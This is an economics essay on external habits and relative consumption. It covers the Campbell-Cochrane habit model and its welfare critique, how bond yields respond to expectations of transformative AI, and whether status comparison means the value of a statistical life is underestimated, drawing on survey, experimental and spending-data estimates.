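Suppose a safe bond pays one dollar next year. You have log utility, consume $60,000 this year and expect to consume $61,200 next year. An extra dollar now adds about 1/60,000 to your utility. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra dollar next year adds 0.99/61,200, about 97% as much, so you would pay up to 97 cents for the bond. If it sells for less, you buy more, which lowers your consumption now and raises it next year until the bond is worth exactly its price to you.

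Every investor makes the same comparison, so the price follows from the saving condition:

price = β × (u₁′ / u₁),

where u₁ is the value of a dollar this year and u₁′ its value next year, averaged over the possible futures. Someone who pays 97 cents for a dollar earns about 3%, which is the bond's yield. If everyone expected consumption to grow by 30%, the price would be 76 cents and the yield 31%.

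With log utility, bond prices are the same whether η is 0 or 0.8, but the planner values shared growth only a fifth as much when η is 0.8. The factor 1 − m scales both marginal values, so it cancels out of bond prices.

### A habit model fitted to share prices

Campbell and Cochrane's 1999 model is the best-known attempt to get more out of prices by assuming an external habit. Let S be the share of consumption above the reference level and s its logarithm. The model has a rule for how s moves:

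s₊₁ = (1−φ)s̄ + φs + λ(s) × (consumption growth − its normal rate).

S is normally 5.7%, and s̄ is the logarithm of that value. With φ = 0.87 a year, half of any deviation of s from s̄ fades in about five years. The function λ sets how strongly s responds to surprises in consumption, and it grows as consumption gets closer to the reference level. λ is normally about 16.5, so when consumption is 1% below trend, the amount above the reference level shrinks by about a sixth. With γ = 2, an extra dollar then becomes about 40% more valuable. Shares lose value at those times, so investors demand a high return for holding them.

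The model also implies a value for m. In its steady state without shocks, a little extra consumption for everyone in one month is worth about 51% as much to the planner as it is privately, so m is about 0.49. This social value depends on the rule for the habit as well as on stock market prices.

### One month of fasting a year

In *Optimal Endowment Destruction under Campbell-Cochrane Habit Formation*, Ljungqvist and Uhlig (2009) looked at larger changes in consumption. They asked whether people would be better off if a government destroyed some of the economy's output.

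Suppose everyone consumes $100 a month, which puts the reference level at $94.30, and only the $5.70 above it counts. If the government takes away 5% of consumption for one month, the model's equations lower the reference level to about $92.70 that month, and only $2.30 of the remaining $95 counts. The next month, consumption returns to $100, yet the reference level falls again, to about $89.70, so $10.30 counts. After one bad month, people benefit from a lower reference level for years.

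A 10% cut lowers the reference level far more, to about $54. Ljungqvist and Uhlig simulated a 10% cut in one month of every year and found a gain equal to a permanent rise in consumption of nearly 16%. A 20% cut causes a loss of about 8%. A 10% cut in one month every ten years is worth 13.4%, almost as much as the yearly cut, because a single cut keeps the reference level low for about a decade.

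Ljungqvist and Uhlig show that Campbell and Cochrane's result, that extra consumption never lowers welfare, holds only for very small changes. A one-off loss of output lowers welfare if it is below 0.07%, about a sixth of the usual monthly fluctuation in consumption growth, but a somewhat larger loss raises welfare. With an ordinary habit that depends linearly on past consumption, destroying output always lowers welfare.

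### The reply

*The Fragile Benefits of Endowment Destruction* (Campbell and Cochrane, 2015) confirms the calculation and traces the result to the model's monthly time steps, which hold λ fixed within each month. In the 5% example, consumption falls while λ is 16.5 and recovers while λ is about 27.8, so s rises by more than it fell.

Campbell and Cochrane repeated the experiment in daily steps, with consumption falling a little each day for 30 days and then recovering the same way. λ changes along with consumption, so the recovery reverses the fall and s ends where it started. Destroying output this gradually is always harmful, and the same is true if consumption moves continuously. A government could still gain by cutting output for a single day, but not if λ adjusted every hour.

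Campbell and Cochrane argue that in the sensible version of their model, the sensitivity function λ adjusts as consumption changes, since otherwise the government could make everyone better off by switching off the electricity for a millisecond. I find this convincing as a defence against the objection that the model makes fasting beneficial. But it isn't evidence about how people adapt, because both versions fit the same data on prices and consumption, and Campbell and Cochrane chose the one that implied a believable policy.

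Campbell and Cochrane's last argument is that a term in utility that depends only on average consumption doesn't affect anyone's choices, so it doesn't affect prices either. If a higher average gave people an extra benefit worth 49% of a private dollar, m would fall from 0.49 to zero, and if it did them further harm worth 30%, m would rise to 0.79. They use this argument to defend their model against criticism about welfare, but it also means the model's success with prices isn't evidence for m = 0.49.

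### What fast growth would do to interest rates

Economists have used the same reasoning to ask what investors expect from AI. In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that inflation-adjusted interest rates for the next 30 to 50 years were low. Investors would have less reason to save if they expected AI to make them far richer or to kill everyone. Either belief should raise rates, so the economists concluded that transformative AI was probably far off or that markets were badly wrong.

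Their paper from later that year, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, starts from the Ramsey rule. With log utility and 1% impatience, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one point, because it lowers the value of money promised in the future by about 1% for each year of delay.

They tested the link with growth using bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which measure the real interest rate fairly directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates came before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Forecasts for 89 countries gave similar results. The long periods overlap, so there are fewer independent observations than there appear to be in the charts. But rates also rose after unexpected news about patents, which is better evidence that growth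 expectations cause rates to change.

An external habit can weaken the link between expected growth and interest rates. Chow and his colleagues describe an extreme case in which people care only about the difference, in dollars, between their consumption and the average. Growth that raises everyone's consumption by the same amount leaves that difference unchanged, so a future dollar is worth as much as before and interest rates don't move. With the ratio form, interest rates do rise. The table shows how many percentage points the yield on a safe bond would rise if everyone came to expect growth of 12% a year instead of 2%. I calculated this from the Ramsey rule, using the curvature for shared changes in consumption.

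| What people compare | Rise in yield, γ = 1 | Rise in yield, γ = 2 | Share of private value the planner counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (η = 0) | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| Ratio to average, η = 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 50% |
| Ratio to average, η = 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 20% |
| Ratio to average, η = 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Only the difference in dollars | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Evidence that interest rates rise with expected growth counts against the last row. It can't distinguish between the other four, even though growth is worth its full private value to the planner in the first row and nothing in the fourth. A jump in interest rates could therefore be good evidence that investors expect an AI boom without showing whether the boom would make people better off.

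Extinction risk raises yields by the same amount in every row, because neighbours' consumption doesn't matter if nobody is alive. But yields can't show how bad investors think extinction would be. If life became more valuable to everyone by a fixed amount each year, dying would be a greater loss, but bond prices would stay the same.

### Bond yields when new AI models come out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) look for changes in investors' beliefs about transformative AI. The 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured yields on US government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after.

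Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi measured the change in yields around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. The fall was statistically significant at the 5% level in a window of 15 days on each side (p = 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested), but not in the 30-day window (p = 0.132).

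They also sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases when the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and changed little around the other 13, when it moved later.

Good news about AI thus seems to lower yields, whereas the simple theory predicts a rise. If everyone is alike and has γ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release cut either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme event, such as extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these cuts add up to about 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of risk, which they admit is surprisingly large.

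An external habit changes the first figure but not the second. In the ratio form with η = ½, the curvature for shared growth is 1.5, so explaining the same fall in yields requires a cut in expected growth of 0.065 points per release, or about 2 points in all. If people cared only about the dollar difference between their own consumption and other people's, no change in shared growth could explain the fall. A change in the chance of the extreme event can't be the whole explanation either. Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones maturing on the same date. A change in the chance that money becomes worthless to everyone should affect both equally, but their relative prices moved, especially for long maturities.

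### Why yields might fall on good news

The puzzle is smaller if AI benefits some people much more than others. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca models an economy in which AI replaces most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero because the gains go to owners of risky assets and the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to do worse.

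Comparison with others would strengthen this effect if γ is above 1. Suppose bond buyers have the ratio form with γ = 2 and η = ½, and expect their own consumption to stay flat while average consumption grows by 10% a year. Falling behind others makes each future dollar more valuable to them, which lowers the yield they will accept by 5 percentage points. If they shared fully in the growth, the yield would instead rise by 15 percentage points. So an external habit does little to explain falling yields when everyone gains equally, but it could explain much more when most people expect to fall behind.

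Rivalry can also push rates up. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that people who are richer when advanced AI arrives will control more of it. Everyone then competes to hold wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates reach 10% to 16%. Part of that return rewards getting ahead of other people, which not everyone can do at once.

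Another explanation is that faster growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than public spending, as Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default, which counts against this explanation. If this explanation is right, part of the change in yields reflects the government's ability to pay rather than comparison between people.

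The kind of model released may matter too. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fall around releases of models that companies keep on their own servers but rise around releases of models that anyone can download. Theories of AI growth that treat all releases alike do not predict this difference.

### Share prices and investment

Share prices are harder to interpret than bond yields. Chow and his colleagues note that faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, while extinction would eliminate those profits. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting unusual movement in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares around the releases.

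*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts instead from what companies spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter assume that the companies expect at least to break even, and calculate that this requires AI to make its own sector about 2.7 times as productive. Allowing for further productivity jumps of the same size, they get between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra US growth in total by 2030. They then use share prices to estimate the chance of more jumps after that at about 4% a year.

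In their model, long-run growth averages about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. Expecting to be richer pushes the rate up, but the outcome is so uncertain that people also want safe savings, which offsets most of the increase. Low bond yields are therefore compatible with high expectations for AI, even when people don't compare their consumption with anyone else's.

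An external habit would change the estimates of interest rates and of the extra return on shares, because both depend on people's preferences. It would affect the growth forecast much less, because that rests mainly on what companies expect to earn. Those earnings depend on what customers will pay for their own benefit, so companies would invest the same amount whatever m is.

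## Do people pay too little for safety when they compare consumption?

Investors ignore the harm their consumption does to others when they decide what to pay for bonds and shares, and workers ignore it when they decide what pay to accept for dangerous jobs. Economists use that pay to estimate the value of safety. If people compare their consumption but not their safety, these estimates may be too low for a risk that everyone shares.

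### What wages in risky jobs measure

The value of a statistical life is the total that a group of people would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. If each of 1,000 workers would give up $1,000 a year to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 1,000, the value is $1 million. It applies to small changes in risk, not to the amount anyone would accept for certain death.

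Economists usually estimate the value of a statistical life from wages, because employers have to pay more for dangerous work than for safe work that is otherwise just as good. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position* (Frank and Sunstein, 2001) gives an example in which wages are 2% lower when the yearly risk of dying at work is lower by 1 in 1,000. A worker on $50,000 then gives up $1,000 a year to avoid that risk, which makes the value $1 million. US agencies in the 1990s used values from $1.5 million, for an airport radar rule, to $5.8 million, for a rule on radon in drinking water.

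The method assumes that workers can easily find another job. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, objects that labour markets usually have unemployment and that equally qualified workers earn very different amounts at different firms. Someone with few alternatives may accept danger for little extra pay, however much they value safety. Economists have argued about this for decades. In *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blogger sides with the critic Peter Dorman but admits that both of them could be wrong. A reader replies that the extra pay may exist even if economists measure it badly.

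### Buying safety alone and together

Comparison with others would cause a problem even if economists perfectly measured the extra pay for risky work. In Frank and Sunstein's example, Smith and Jones each choose between a safe job at $300 a week and a risky one at $350. Each values safety at $100 a week. Each also values earning more than the other at $100 and counts earning less as a $100 loss.

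If Smith and Jones both take the safe job, each has the equivalent of $400 a week, and if both take the risky job, each has $350. But if Jones takes the safe job, Smith can get $450 by taking the risky one. If Jones takes the risky job, Smith gets $350 by doing the same and only $300 by staying safe. Jones faces the same choice, so both take the risky job. An economist who watched them turn down safety at a price of $50 a week would conclude that it is worth less than $50 to them, even though it is worth $100.

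The general adjustment follows from the value of a shared dollar. Let L be the utility that a person would lose by dying, so that a small cut in risk, Δ, is worth Δ × L. Someone who pays for it alone loses u₁ for each dollar, and will pay up to Δ × L/u₁. The private value of a statistical life is therefore L/u₁. If everyone pays, average consumption falls as well, and each dollar costs a person only u₁ + u₂, or (1 − m) × u₁. Everyone would then pay up to Δ × L/((1 − m) × u₁), so

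shared value = private value / (1 − m).

With m = ½, a worker who would pay $1,000 for safety if no one else paid would pay $2,000 if everyone else paid the same amount. The safety benefit is the same in both cases, but in the second the worker's consumption doesn't fall relative to other people's.

This weakens a common argument against making people buy more safety than they choose. In *The value of a statistical life*, Sunstein (2013) defends using private values in what he calls the easy cases, where the people a rule protects also pay for it. He argues that forcing them to buy protection they don't think is in their interest hardly helps them. But a rule that put both Smith and Jones in safe jobs would leave each $50 a week better off, although each would have refused the safe job on his own.

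### From $4 million to between $4.7 and $7 million

Frank and Sunstein took $4 million as the government's figure and argued that it should be between $4.7 million and $7 million. They began with the percentage by which a person's income would have to rise to make up for a 1% rise in everyone else's. In the ratio form, this percentage equals η, and therefore m.

For the lower figure, they used a Dutch survey suggesting that a family needs about 3.3% more income to make up for a 10% rise in other people's, so m is about one-third. They added a third to the $1,000 a worker pays for safety, then halved the addition because they assumed that half of the people a worker compares himself with are colleagues at the same firm, who have the same safe conditions and have taken the same pay cut. That leaves an increase of 17%, to $4.7 million.

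The upper figure comes from differences in pay within firms. If people like to earn more than their colleagues, the most productive workers will accept less than they produce in return for a high rank, and the least productive will demand more than they produce. Pay should then rise by less than a dollar for each extra dollar a worker brings in. It rose by 70 cents for estate agents, who spend little time together, by 24 cents for car salespeople, and by less than 9 cents for research chemists, who work closely together.

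Frank and Sunstein assumed that estate agents don't care about rank, so other factors must explain the 30 cents missing from their pay. They rounded the chemists' figure up to 10 cents and added the 30 to get 40 cents. They inferred that a chemist would be as happy with a $4,000 raise for himself alone as with a $10,000 raise for everyone in the group, which makes m equal to 0.6. Halving the correction as before gives an increase of 75%, to $7 million.

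Applying the formula above directly to the two ends of their range gives m of about 0.15 and 0.43. Both are lower than the values they started from, mainly because colleagues already share half the cost. If a fraction s of the comparison group already shares the cost, the private value should be multiplied by (1 − sm)/(1 − m). The table shows the results for a private value of $4 million.

| Strength of comparison (m) | No one in the group already shares the cost | Half do | Everyone does |
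|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $5.0 million | $4.5 million | $4.0 million |
| ⅓ | $6.0 million | $5.0 million | $4.0 million |
| 0.5 | $8.0 million | $6.0 million | $4.0 million |
| 0.6 | $10.0 million | $7.0 million | $4.0 million |

Frank and Sunstein's upper figure fits the formula exactly. Their lower figure should have been $5 million, because they added a third to the worker's payment instead of dividing it by two-thirds.

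The upper figure depends heavily on what else keeps chemists' pay so equal. For example, firms may protect workers against the risk of being less productive than the workers had hoped, or may find individual output hard to measure. Frank and Sunstein thought both explanations unlikely. If such factors accounted for 50 cents of each dollar instead of 30, m would be 0.4 and the adjusted value would be about $5.3 million. Frank and Sunstein described their estimate as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

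### What income tax already corrects

Frank and Sunstein leave out income tax, although wage studies usually record pay before tax. Suppose a worker gives up $1,000 of pay for a safer job and the marginal tax rate is 30%. The worker loses only $700 of consumption, so the private value of the safety, measured in consumption, is $700. The government loses the other $300, which it would have returned to everyone. With m = ⅓, the shared value is $700/(2/3), or $1,050, which is only $50 more than the $1,000 in the wage data.

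If the tax rate equals m, the two amounts are the same. The tax that stops people from working too much also stops them from taking too much risk for pay. With a 30% tax and Frank and Sunstein's assumption about colleagues, the table's $5 million and $7 million become $3.5 million and $4.9 million. At the lower strength of comparison, the original $4 million is therefore too high. But income tax does not correct spending on safety from take-home pay. Someone choosing between a safer car and a more stylish one gives up a full dollar of other consumption for each dollar of safety, so the whole correction applies.

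Governments can also provide goods directly. *Relative Consumption Preferences and Public Provision of Private Goods* (Koenig and Lausen, 2017) shows that this can make an economy more efficient by moving people away from goods they buy for status. But governments have to raise the money through taxes, and *Public Safety under Imperfect Taxation* (Treich and Yang, 2021) finds in simulations based on the COVID-19 pandemic that flaws in the tax system are a reason to use a lower value of a statistical life. The reduction may be smaller if people compare consumption, because Wendner and Goulder found that taxes on labour then do less harm than economists usually think.

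### Comparing safety and caring about colleagues

Frank and Sunstein concede that people may compare their safety too, because a risk at work seems less objectionable where similar risks are common. Let b be the share of the value of extra safety that comes from being safer than others. When everyone becomes safer, each person gets only 1 − b of the private benefit, so

shared value = private value × (1 − b)/(1 − m).

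With m = ½, the shared value is 1.6 times the private value if b is 0.2, equal to it if b is ½, and 0.6 times it if b is 0.7. Frank and Sunstein think b is smaller than m because people can't easily see how safe someone else's job is, and because most of the value of staying alive doesn't depend on other people's risks. Both reasons are plausible, but they are not measurements of b or m.

*Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, a reply to Frank and Sunstein's article, makes the same objection and adds that their figures imply people would be willing to spend $6,000 of a $10,000 raise to stop their colleagues from getting the same raise. The reply cites direct evidence that only a minority of people behave as Frank and Sunstein assume, and argues that some would pay to raise their colleagues' salaries. It concludes that the evidence is too limited to show whether the proposed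 policies would make people better or worse off.

A minority can still matter because m is an average. If 40% of people lose 60 cents' worth of satisfaction when others gain a dollar, and the other 60% gain 10 cents' worth, then m is 0.24 − 0.06, or 0.18, and the shared value is 22% above the private one. If everyone lost 60 cents' worth, m would be 0.6 and the shared value would be 150% above the private one.

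Some critics of Frank and Sunstein object that governments shouldn't reward envy. Frank and Sunstein reply that other people's consumption changes what a person needs. Someone in a remote Indian village can live well without a car, but a middle-class resident of Los Angeles can hardly take part in ordinary life without one, whether or not they envy anybody. The formula depends only on how much a rise in others' consumption reduces the value of one's own, whatever the reason.

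### Does wage rank show that comparison doesn't matter?

The economists Thomas Kniesner and Kip Viscusi (2002) rejected the proposal altogether in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis*. They argue there is no reason to believe that relative position matters much, either to people's decisions in general or to the valuation of regulations. They would rather see agencies do ordinary cost-benefit studies more carefully.

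One argument against the proposal is that the sums are small. In Kniesner and Viscusi's data, American workers face an average risk of about 4 deaths a year per 100,000 workers. At a value of $4.7 million per statistical life, the average worker earns about $190 a year extra for taking that risk, which is too little to raise their status among their neighbours. But the direct loss from giving up $190 of consumption is also small, and the correction depends only on the ratio between the loss of status and this direct loss. The objection works if people don't notice small differences in consumption at all, in which case m would be close to zero for small purchases of safety.

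Dangerous jobs may also carry low prestige. If so, part of the extra pay makes up for the low prestige, and the wage data overstate what workers would pay for safety alone.

Kniesner and Viscusi (2005), in *Value of a Statistical Life*, tested this idea with wage data. They estimated how much pay rises with the risk of death among otherwise similar American workers, first without and then with a control for each worker's rank in the wage distribution of their state, or among people of the same sex in the state. If workers accept too little extra pay for danger because the money also raises their rank, holding rank fixed should raise the estimated value of a statistical life. Instead, the estimate fell by 25 to 33 percent, from about $4.7 million to between $3.2 million and $3.5 million. Rank within other comparison groups, such as people of similar age and education, had no significant effect.

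This result is weak evidence about m, because a worker's rank depends on the wage the study tries to explain. Suppose two similar workers live in the same state and one earns more because the job is riskier. The extra pay also raises that worker's rank, so holding rank fixed removes much of the pay difference that would have shown the price of risk. If all the workers were in a single group and the estimate controlled perfectly for rank, no pay difference would remain and the estimated value of a statistical life would be zero, however much people valued safety or status.

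Even a perfect estimate from wages would show only the private price, L/u₁, because choices that people make alone don't reveal u₂. Frank and Sunstein claim that a whole society should use a different price, not that economists have measured the private one wrongly.

Choices that groups make together would be better evidence. American studies tend to find a higher value of a statistical life among union members than among other workers. Frank and Sunstein's argument predicts this if unions settle pay and safety for a whole workforce, but union members may also get more danger pay because their unions bargain harder.

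### Rules that cover only some workers

Kniesner and Viscusi also doubt that any regulation could leave everyone's relative position unchanged. Frank and Sunstein discuss a rule that protects only dental workers and lowers their pay. Suppose it costs each dental worker $1,000 and m is ½. If dental workers compare themselves mostly with people in other jobs, they bear the full $1,000, because those people's consumption hasn't changed. But the people in other jobs now do better by comparison, and their gains total $500 per dental worker. The cost to society is therefore $500 per dental worker, the same as under a rule that covered everyone.

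The value society should place on safety doesn't depend on how many people a rule covers, but the rule's popularity does. Dental workers might vote against a safety rule that covered only them and support the same rule if it applied to all workers. But coal miners who compare themselves mostly with other coal miners would feel the benefit of a rule for miners alone.

Frank and Sunstein assume that workers pay for their own protection through lower wages. They cite evidence that early twentieth-century workers' compensation laws cut the earnings of non-union workers by about a dollar for each dollar of benefits. Workers might respond to lower pay by working overtime to catch up with their neighbours, which would undo some of the gain.

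### Surveys in which everyone pays

Economists also ask people directly what they would pay for safety, and the right way to correct their answers depends on the question. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2008) made this point in *When the Joneses' consumption hurts* for public goods, which benefit everyone at once, such as cleaner air or a rule that lowers everyone's risk.

Suppose m is ½ and a household would pay $200 for a filter that makes its own water safer. If a survey asked the household about a tax on everyone to make the whole water supply safer by the same amount, it would accept a tax of up to $400, because its neighbours would be paying too. Dividing this second answer by 1 − m would give $800, which counts the correction twice. However, people will give the $400 answer only if they consider their neighbours' bills, and some may think only of their own.

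*State-Variable Public Goods and Social Comparisons over Time* (Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2013) extends the theory to goods that last, such as a stable climate. The usual rule is that the government should provide more of a public good until the total that people would pay for a little extra equals its cost. Under certain conditions, this rule needs no correction if people compare themselves with others' current consumption and the survey asks what they would pay if everyone paid.

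That result fails if people compare themselves with what others consumed in the past. In that case, everyone's payment this year doesn't change this year's standard but lowers next year's. In Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman's model, part of that benefit goes to the next generation, who aren't among the people surveyed.

If people look ahead and compare their consumption only with their own past, the amount they would pay for safety needs no correction under either kind of question. In the earlier example, such a person values an extra dollar at 51.5 cents, so they would pay about $1,940 for a cut in risk that someone with an external habit would buy for $1,000. The economist Charles Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six years of consumption. An estimate like this needs raising only to the extent that people's habits are external and the evidence behind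 it comes from choices they made alone.

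## How strong are external habits in the data?

Frank and Sunstein based their values of m, from a third to 0.6, on one Dutch survey and on pay within firms. Other economists have looked for external habits in happiness surveys, choices between imaginary societies and household spending. They can use the first two to estimate both quantities that m compares, the loss from other people's consumption and the gain from one's own. Spending records show only whether people copy one another, not whether other people's consumption makes them worse off.

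### Richer neighbours and life satisfaction

If a 10% higher income goes with 0.10 points more life satisfaction, and 10% richer neighbours go with 0.04 points less, then m is about 0.4.

Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched Americans' reported happiness to average earnings in their local areas, each with at least 100,000 people. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as an equal fall in a household's own income. Taken literally, this result implies that m is near 1, so growth shared by everyone would be worth almost nothing.

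That reading is probably too strong. One year's income in a survey is a poor guide to what a household can afford over its life, so the estimated benefit of own income is too small. If this error halved the estimate, a true m of 0.4 would look like 0.8. Rents are also higher where the neighbours are rich, which makes people worse off even if they don't compare themselves with their neighbours.

Other errors make m look too small. In *Local neighbors as positives, regional neighbors as negatives*, Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham (2017) note that richer neighbours can affect a person through public goods and hopes about their own future income, among other ways. In their Gallup data, people report higher well-being if others in their ZIP code earn more, but lower well-being if others in their metropolitan area do. *Neighbors' Income, Public Goods and Well-Being* finds the same pattern in a large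 American health survey and traces the ZIP-code effect to public goods and to local unemployment, crime and poverty.

A 2014 conference paper, *Where the streets have no name*, reports no link between well-being and the incomes of people in the same area, whether the area is a ZIP code or one of the larger areas Luttmer used, but it does find that people are less happy when others their own age earn more. Perhaps neighbours are the wrong comparison group. In *Relative Income and Subjective Well-being*, the effect of relative income in the United States is larger when the benchmark is the median income of demographically similar people than when it is the local median, and larger still when it is the income a machine-learning model predicts for the person. But people who earn much less than a model predicts may be ill or recently out of work, which would make them unhappy anyway.

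An experiment can avoid these problems. Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?*, told randomly chosen mid-career Finns where their income ranked within one of several groups. This had a strong effect on satisfaction with income but a weaker one on satisfaction with life. The result is good evidence that comparison affects how people feel, but it doesn't give a value for m, because nobody's income changed and so the effect of comparison can't be set against the benefit of a higher income. The gap between the two effects also suggests that studies of income satisfaction overstate m, since people can hardly judge whether an income is satisfactory without comparing it with something.

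### Choosing between imaginary societies

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked people at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 and others $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. About half chose the first. In the ratio form, someone prefers the first world if 50/25^η is larger than 100/200^η, which requires η above one-third. Since about half chose it, the median person's m is about a third in the ratio form, and about 0.29 in the difference form.

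Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002), in *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, refined the method with a series of choices in which relative position mattered more and more. Swedish students chose on behalf of an imagined grandchild, which made it less awkward to admit caring about status. Suppose a student is indifferent between a society where the grandchild earns $50,000 and the average is $60,000, and one where the grandchild earns $40,000 and the average is $30,000. Then $10,000 of the grandchild's income makes up for $30,000 of other people's, and m is a third. The typical answer implied an m of about 0.35.

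Johansson-Stenman and colleagues also found that an extra dollar for one person can lower total welfare, even at incomes that are far from extreme. With γ = 2, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice the average as to the average person. If m is 0.35, giving the richer person a dollar takes away 35 cents' worth of satisfaction from others and adds only 25 cents' worth for the person who gets it.

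Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005) asked students in Costa Rica similar questions in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* About 45% of the value the students placed on extra income came from the improvement in their relative income.

These experiments measure m directly, because each choice sets a person's own gain against other people's. However, no one in them gave up real money. Students may also think more about rank than older people do, or may find the question odd. The similar answers from three countries give the results some support, but the experiments share most of these weaknesses.

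### Copying neighbours and co-workers

Data on real spending avoid the problem of imaginary choices, but two neighbours may both spend more because the local factory has raised wages rather than because one influences the other. De Giorgi, Frederiksen and Pistaferri (2020), in *Consumption Network Effects*, used Danish tax and employment records to separate the two explanations. Spouses usually work in different places, so a person's co-workers are linked, through their spouses' jobs, to people that person has never met. If a change in spending starts among those strangers and reaches the person through the co-workers, a shared local shock is an unlikely cause. The study found that co-workers' spending affects a household's own spending.

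*Thy Neighbor's Misfortune* (2021) finds that after someone in Singapore went bankrupt, other people in the same building cut their card spending by about 3%. They may have done so because they compare themselves with their neighbours and the standard they have to meet had fallen, but the bankruptcy could also have frightened them into saving.

In *Conspicuous Consumption and Visible Inequality*, Ferrer, Gonzalez and Nesterova (2025) studied American households from 1984 to 2018. They counted clothing, personal care, vehicles and meals out as visible goods, and assumed that people compare themselves with others in the same broad age group and region. From 2010 to 2018, greater inequality in a group's visible spending led households to spend more on visible goods, spend less on other things, and save less. Without these effects, average spending could have been up to 25% lower. They found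 nothing comparable before the Great Recession, and suggest that low interest rates and social media explain the change.

Two age groups and four regions give only eight comparison groups in any year, which is not many for such a large effect. But broad groups make it less likely that the result comes from similar people moving to the same place. How much people overspend depends on how easily they can move money from saving and less visible goods, as well as on how much their spending hurts others, so the 25% isn't an estimate of m.

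### Separating one's own past from other people's spending

A few studies estimate both kinds of habit at once. In *Envy and Habits*, Casado, Alvarez-Cuadrado and colleagues (2012) used 35,957 observations on 12,064 Spanish households, each followed for up to eight quarters between 1985 and 1996. They estimated how a household's spending growth varied with its neighbours' spending growth and with its own growth in the previous quarter. The coefficient was 0.22 for neighbours' growth and between 0.32 and 0.35 for the household's own past growth.

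A household that looks ahead and has a coefficient of 0.33 on its own past consumption values an extra dollar at 67 cents. Its neighbours lose 22 cents, so m is 22/67, or about 0.33. Using 0.22 itself as m would understate the externality by a third. Casado and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ravina of American credit-card holders, with coefficients of about 0.3 on others' consumption and 0.5 on the household's own past consumption. The same arithmetic gives an m of 0.6. The published version of *Envy and Habits* has both weights at a third, which gives 0.5.

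All these values of m assume that the extent to which people copy others' spending measures how much that spending harms them. The estimates are also fragile. Before Casado and colleagues corrected for errors in the data, the effect of neighbours' spending was small and that of past spending had the wrong sign. Their survey covered an average of only about five households per neighbourhood. But the estimate for neighbours hardly changed when they controlled for local unemployment and the neighbours' age, education and income.

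Havránek, Rusnák and Sokolova (2015), in *Habit Formation in Consumption*, collected 567 estimates of habit strength from 69 studies. An estimate of 0 means no habit, and an estimate of 1 means that only consumption above the full reference level counts toward utility.

| Data and type of habit | Number of estimates | Mean | Middle 90% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households, internal | 154 | 0.03 | −0.40 to 0.60 |
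| Households, external | 36 | 0.40 | 0.06 to 0.96 |
| Whole economies, internal | 190 | 0.46 | −0.28 to 0.97 |
| Whole economies, external | 187 | 0.71 | 0.21 to 1.00 |

Negative values usually arise because goods last. Someone who bought shoes last month doesn't need another pair this month, which looks like the opposite of a habit. The published version (2017) extends the collection to 597 estimates from 81 studies, and the averages are still 0.1 for household data and 0.6 for whole economies.

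The household estimate of 0.40 for external habits looks like the most useful number here, but it rests on narrow evidence. None of the figures in that row changed when Havránek and colleagues gave equal weight to each study instead of each estimate, as would happen if all 36 estimates came from a single study. Casado and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies of this kind, Ravina's and one that found values from 0.11 to 0.44.

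### Why aggregate data can't settle the matter

Suppose that everyone is alike, and that average spending grows by 1% this quarter and 0.6% the next. Each household may be responding to its own spending growth last quarter or to its neighbours', but the two growth rates are the same. People with an internal habit also look ahead, but this doesn't help to tell the two habits apart if the return on saving is constant, because the difference cancels, as in Cochrane's example. Carroll and colleagues argued in 1997 that aggregate data can't distinguish the two habits for reasons like these.

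The table nevertheless shows a gap between 0.46 and 0.71. Havránek and colleagues see this as evidence against Carroll's argument. But researchers who use aggregate data decide in advance which kind of habit their model contains, so the gap may come from how they build and estimate those models.

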